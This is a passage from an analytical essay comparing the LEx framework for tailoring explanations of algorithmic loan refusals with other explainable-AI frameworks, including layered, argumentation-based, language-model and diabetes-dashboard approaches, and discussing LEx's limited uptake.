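Companies can also placate customers without telling them how to do better. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments on explanations of a decision's purpose. These explanations could increase customer satisfaction, and people saw them as fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How to appease your customers after your algorithm rejects them*, customers who received such an explanation contacted support less often, but explanations of how the algorithm had decided gave people a clearer idea of what to change. A bank that counted only complaints could therefore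 choose a message that keeps applicants calm but teaches them very little.

The loan study gives a reason to think LEx's approach of giving advice on request could work. Singh and colleagues took their suggestions from ordinary personal finance websites. They suspect that people are comfortable reading such advice on their own but dislike being told it in an explanation.

But none of the experiments on types of explanation described above included such an offer, so they can't show how many people would take it up. A bank could find out by offering advice to some refused applicants and giving it to others straight away, then comparing how many in each group reapply successfully and how many complain. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly recommends that developers write down what they expect people to do with an explanation and then check whether they do it.

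## Similar frameworks and the reception of LEx

Other researchers have also tried to fit explanations to the people who receive them. Like LEx, most of their frameworks have layers or start from who needs the explanation. But they mainly adjust which recipient gets what, which technique produces the explanation, or what form it takes, while LEx adjusts how much one person hears about a decision. A designer using LEx may leave out useful content because it might hurt that person.

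### Layers for different recipients

In 2018, three years before LEx, Alun Preece, Richard Tomsett and their colleagues proposed "layered" explanations. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019), a paper on military intelligence, summarises the idea and distinguishes six kinds of recipient. In a bank, these would be the people who build the lending model, the staff who run it, the loan officer who acts on its output, the applicant, the past borrowers whose data trained it, and the auditors.

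The system packs everything these people might need into one bundle, and each of them takes out the relevant part. The bundle has three layers:

- Traceability connects the output to what happened inside the model.
- Justification relates the output to the input in terms that people can follow.
- Assurance refers to policies and other background knowledge, to give people confidence that the system does the right thing.

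In their example, cameras in a public market pick up what looks like violence, but sound recordings reveal rhythmic chanting, and the crowd is actually performing a local dance. The traceability layer would identify the movements and sounds that mattered, and the justification layer would explain why they amount to a dance. The assurance layer would show that the system had considered both a harmless and an aggressive reading. Comparing outcomes belongs to the top layer in this framework but to the middle layer in LEx, so the layer numbers don't correspond. In both frameworks each layer builds on the one below, although *LEx* doesn't cite the 2018 work.

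After refusing Evan's loan, the bank could use these layers to send its engineers details of how the model works and its auditors an explanation of how the decision relates to lending policy. The layers wouldn't help the bank decide whether to tell Evan to look for a better-paid job.

### Choosing a technique by argument

Methnani, Dignum and Theodorou (2023), in *Clash of the Explainers*, propose software that chooses between explanation techniques by weighing arguments for and against each one. The arguments use facts about the techniques and a profile of the recipient. Some arguments attack others, and the designer's stated preferences determine which attacks succeed. An argument stands if nothing successfully attacks it, or if another argument that stands defeats its attacker.

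Methnani and colleagues give the example of an estate agency whose model has priced a customer's house lower than she expected. The agency can explain the price with LIME, which lists the influential features, or with a contrastive explanation. Its priorities are trustworthiness, then low computing costs, then a short explanation. Methnani and colleagues conclude that the agency should reject LIME, because someone could manipulate its output to hide a bias. The agency instead gives the customer the contrastive explanation that an extra balcony would have brought the price she wanted.

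An advantage of this approach is that anyone can check the reasoning, and checking it reveals a mistake in the example. The rule that eliminates LIME applies only to techniques that need a lot of computation, but LIME is listed as needing little. The listed facts also don't establish that the contrastive technique is trustworthy. Read literally, the rules favour LIME. A designer who makes a similar mistake with LEx leaves no such record, because the procedure relies on judgement and doesn't require her to write down her reasons.

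If no argument stands, the software gives a default explanation, because Methnani and colleagues believe that "some explanation is better than none", but LEx includes a baseline with no explanation among the designer's options. The two approaches differ less than this suggests, because the default is for cases where the software can't reach a conclusion, not for explanations that someone has judged hurtful. A shop that recommends a product because of a customer's age may do better to give no explanation, but a lender usually can't do that because the law often requires reasons.

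A designer could also build LEx's concern with sensitivity into this software by adding a rule against advice that might offend and stating when the applicant's need for advice outweighs that rule. She would then have to decide what difference high stakes make, which LEx leaves unclear. The software would have to compare finished messages, though, because techniques such as LIME aren't offensive in themselves. It would also need information about what offends the recipient. Methnani and colleagues assume that an accurate profile of the recipient already exists, and they have yet to test the approach with users.

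### Who, what and how

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) divide the design of an explanation into three questions that resemble those in LEx: who needs it, what it should explain and how to deliver it. They sort recipients into developers, operators (such as doctors), validators (such as auditors) and subjects (the people a decision affects). The "what" question covers the choice of technique, including whether to explain one decision or the model's overall behaviour and how much computing time the team has available. The "how" question covers the format, which can be numbers, charts, text or an interactive tool.

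They suggest giving subjects contrastive explanations or plain language that connects the decision to their own lives and takes little effort to follow. Evan would therefore get roughly the same message as under LEx, but for a different reason. Their list of techniques doesn't include advice, so a designer who follows it never has to consider withholding any.

Their worked example is an imaginary hospital model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days. A clinician sees a bar chart of the main reasons for one patient's high risk: a recent emergency admission, low sodium and high blood pressure. The accompanying plain-English sentence omits the blood pressure and adds "multiple prior readmissions". This is probably a slip, but it shows how easily a change of format can alter the content. A designer who uses LEx to rate a draft for sensitivity would have no reason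 to notice the discrepancy.

Dhar and colleagues point out that designing for the clinician leaves out the patient. They warn more generally that developers tend to get detailed explanations while affected people get vague ones, which tell them enough to comply with a decision but not enough to challenge it. They don't discuss LEx, but their warning is relevant to it because a bank could use an applicant's feelings as an excuse to tell him less, and he wouldn't know what it had left out.

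### Explanations from a language model

*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of explanation. At the first, technical tools and specialist knowledge produce an explanation of the model's output. At the second, experts such as bankers or doctors question and refine that explanation. At the third, a language model turns the result into a conversation that the public can follow.

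They illustrate the framework with conversations about refused loans, which they generated with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. In one, a bank using a simple decision tree refuses an applicant because his credit score is 580 and the minimum is 600. He asks how to improve his chances, and GPT-4 advises him to pay his bills on time, reduce his debts and avoid new credit inquiries. This resembles moving to Layer 3 in LEx when the applicant asks for more.

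The advice is sensible, but it leaves out that another 20 points would have got him the loan. The tree approves anyone with a score of at least 600 and at least two years in work, and he has worked for six. GPT-4's answer also recommends a stable income and long-term employment, and presents a better score only as a way to become eligible for "full evaluation". Newer language models would probably make this mistake less often, but a bank would still need to check their answers against the lending model.

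In another conversation, GPT-4 tells an applicant who earns $28,000 that an income of around $50,000 might improve his evaluation. This answer may not offend him, since he had asked about a higher income. But the first reply had already mentioned his income without any check on whether the subject might upset him. Bello and colleagues want AI systems to be "culturally sensitive" but don't include a step for making that check. They describe their framework as a conceptual foundation that needs more testing. They also suggest that future systems adapt explanations to how critical a decision is, which is close to the stakes rating in LEx.

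### Choosing between the frameworks

| Framework | What it adjusts | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Layered explanations (2018) | Which part of a shared explanation each recipient gets | Engineers, decision-makers and auditors all need to examine the same output |
| LEx (2021) | How much one person hears | The reasons or the advice might upset the person affected |
| Argumentation (2023) | The explanation technique | A company has to justify its choice of technique |
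| Who, what and how (2025) | The technique and format for each group | A team is designing its explanations from scratch |
| Three levels (2025) | The wording and the conversation | Recipients can ask follow-up questions |

A designer can combine these frameworks. A bank could use the "who, what and how" questions to settle on contrastive explanations for applicants, then use LEx to decide whether to add advice. If it delivers the explanations through a chatbot, it could apply LEx to the opening message and let applicants ask for the rest.

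There is little evidence for preferring any of these frameworks over the others. The 2023 and 2025 proposals rely on invented cases, and LEx relies on worked examples, so the choice depends mainly on the designer's problem. LEx is the most relevant for a designer worried about hurting someone, because it is the only one of the five with a rating for emotional reaction.

### Citations and uptake

LEx seems to have had little influence. By December 2026, searches for its title had found no paper that applies it, tests it or criticises it at length, although such searches can easily miss papers that cite it in passing.

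Some papers on closely related subjects don't mention LEx. Methnani et al. and Dhar et al. cite other work by Ehsan, Riedl and Miller, but not LEx.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024), a later overview by two of LEx's authors, also leaves out the framework. It discusses what explainable AI can still achieve when models are too large or too secret to inspect. It cites the proposal for the 2021 workshop where LEx appeared, and it cites the directive explanations article in a passage on "actionability", meaning what people can do with the information in an explanation.

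One of Ehsan and Riedl's suggestions does resemble LEx, in that it still lets designers deliberately withhold information. Designers list the mismatches between how they expect a system to work and how it works in practice, such as when a model learns from North American data but serves people in South Asia. They then choose which mismatches to reveal to users and which to conceal. Unlike in LEx, they base this choice on whether revealing a mismatch gives users more control over how they use the system, without considering users' feelings about it.

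### Directive explanations in a diabetes study

Directive explanations have spread further than LEx, which sets limits on them. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya and Stiglic (2023) cite Singh and colleagues for the idea that explanations should guide people towards the outcome they want, but they don't cite LEx. Their team built a dashboard that shows nurses and doctors a patient's risk of developing type 2 diabetes, using a model trained on health records from five Slovenian primary care institutions.

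To recommend ways of lowering the risk, the dashboard searches for a contrastive explanation among features that patients can change, such as waist size and physical activity, and ignores age and gender. It then turns the result into advice. For example, it presents a change from "low" to "moderate" activity as a recommendation to exercise for 30 minutes a day. The dashboard estimates how much each recommendation would reduce the risk and rates it as "easy" or "difficult". For measurements such as waist size, a change of up to 10% counts as easy. This rating is crude, since losing a tenth of one's waistline may be very hard, but it addresses feasibility, which LEx doesn't rate.

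After interviewing 11 health professionals about an early version, the team tested the dashboard online with 45 professionals and 51 people with diabetes. All 45 professionals and 45 of the 51 patients suggested correct actions for a high-risk patient. However, most people in both groups said the most actionable part was a colour-coded summary of the patient's data, not the list of recommendations. One interviewed professional had called such advice "too general for one patient". The team tested all parts of the dashboard together, so the results don't show how much the advice helped.

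The researchers also asked whether each part of the dashboard was understandable, useful and trustworthy, but not whether it was upsetting. The dashboard uses red to mark factors that raise the risk, which can include body mass index. A designer who used LEx would probably rate a message about someone's weight as highly sensitive and ask patients how they felt about it. Even if asked, the participants in this study would have been reacting to other people's records, much as the workers in the loan study were judging advice for invented applicants.

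Bhattacharya and Stiglic also use "directive" more loosely than Singh and colleagues do. They apply the term to interactive charts that help people work out what to do, as well as to explicit advice, and the dashboard doesn't plan a sequence of steps towards the goal. The general aim of helping people act has therefore spread more clearly than the formal method.

Nobody has documented why directive explanations caught on more than LEx. Experiments and a journal article may have helped them, and LEx had neither. The gaps in LEx's procedure may also have made it hard to apply or test. But many researchers may never have come across it, and a company could use it without publishing anything, so the lack of citations is not evidence that people considered LEx and rejected it.
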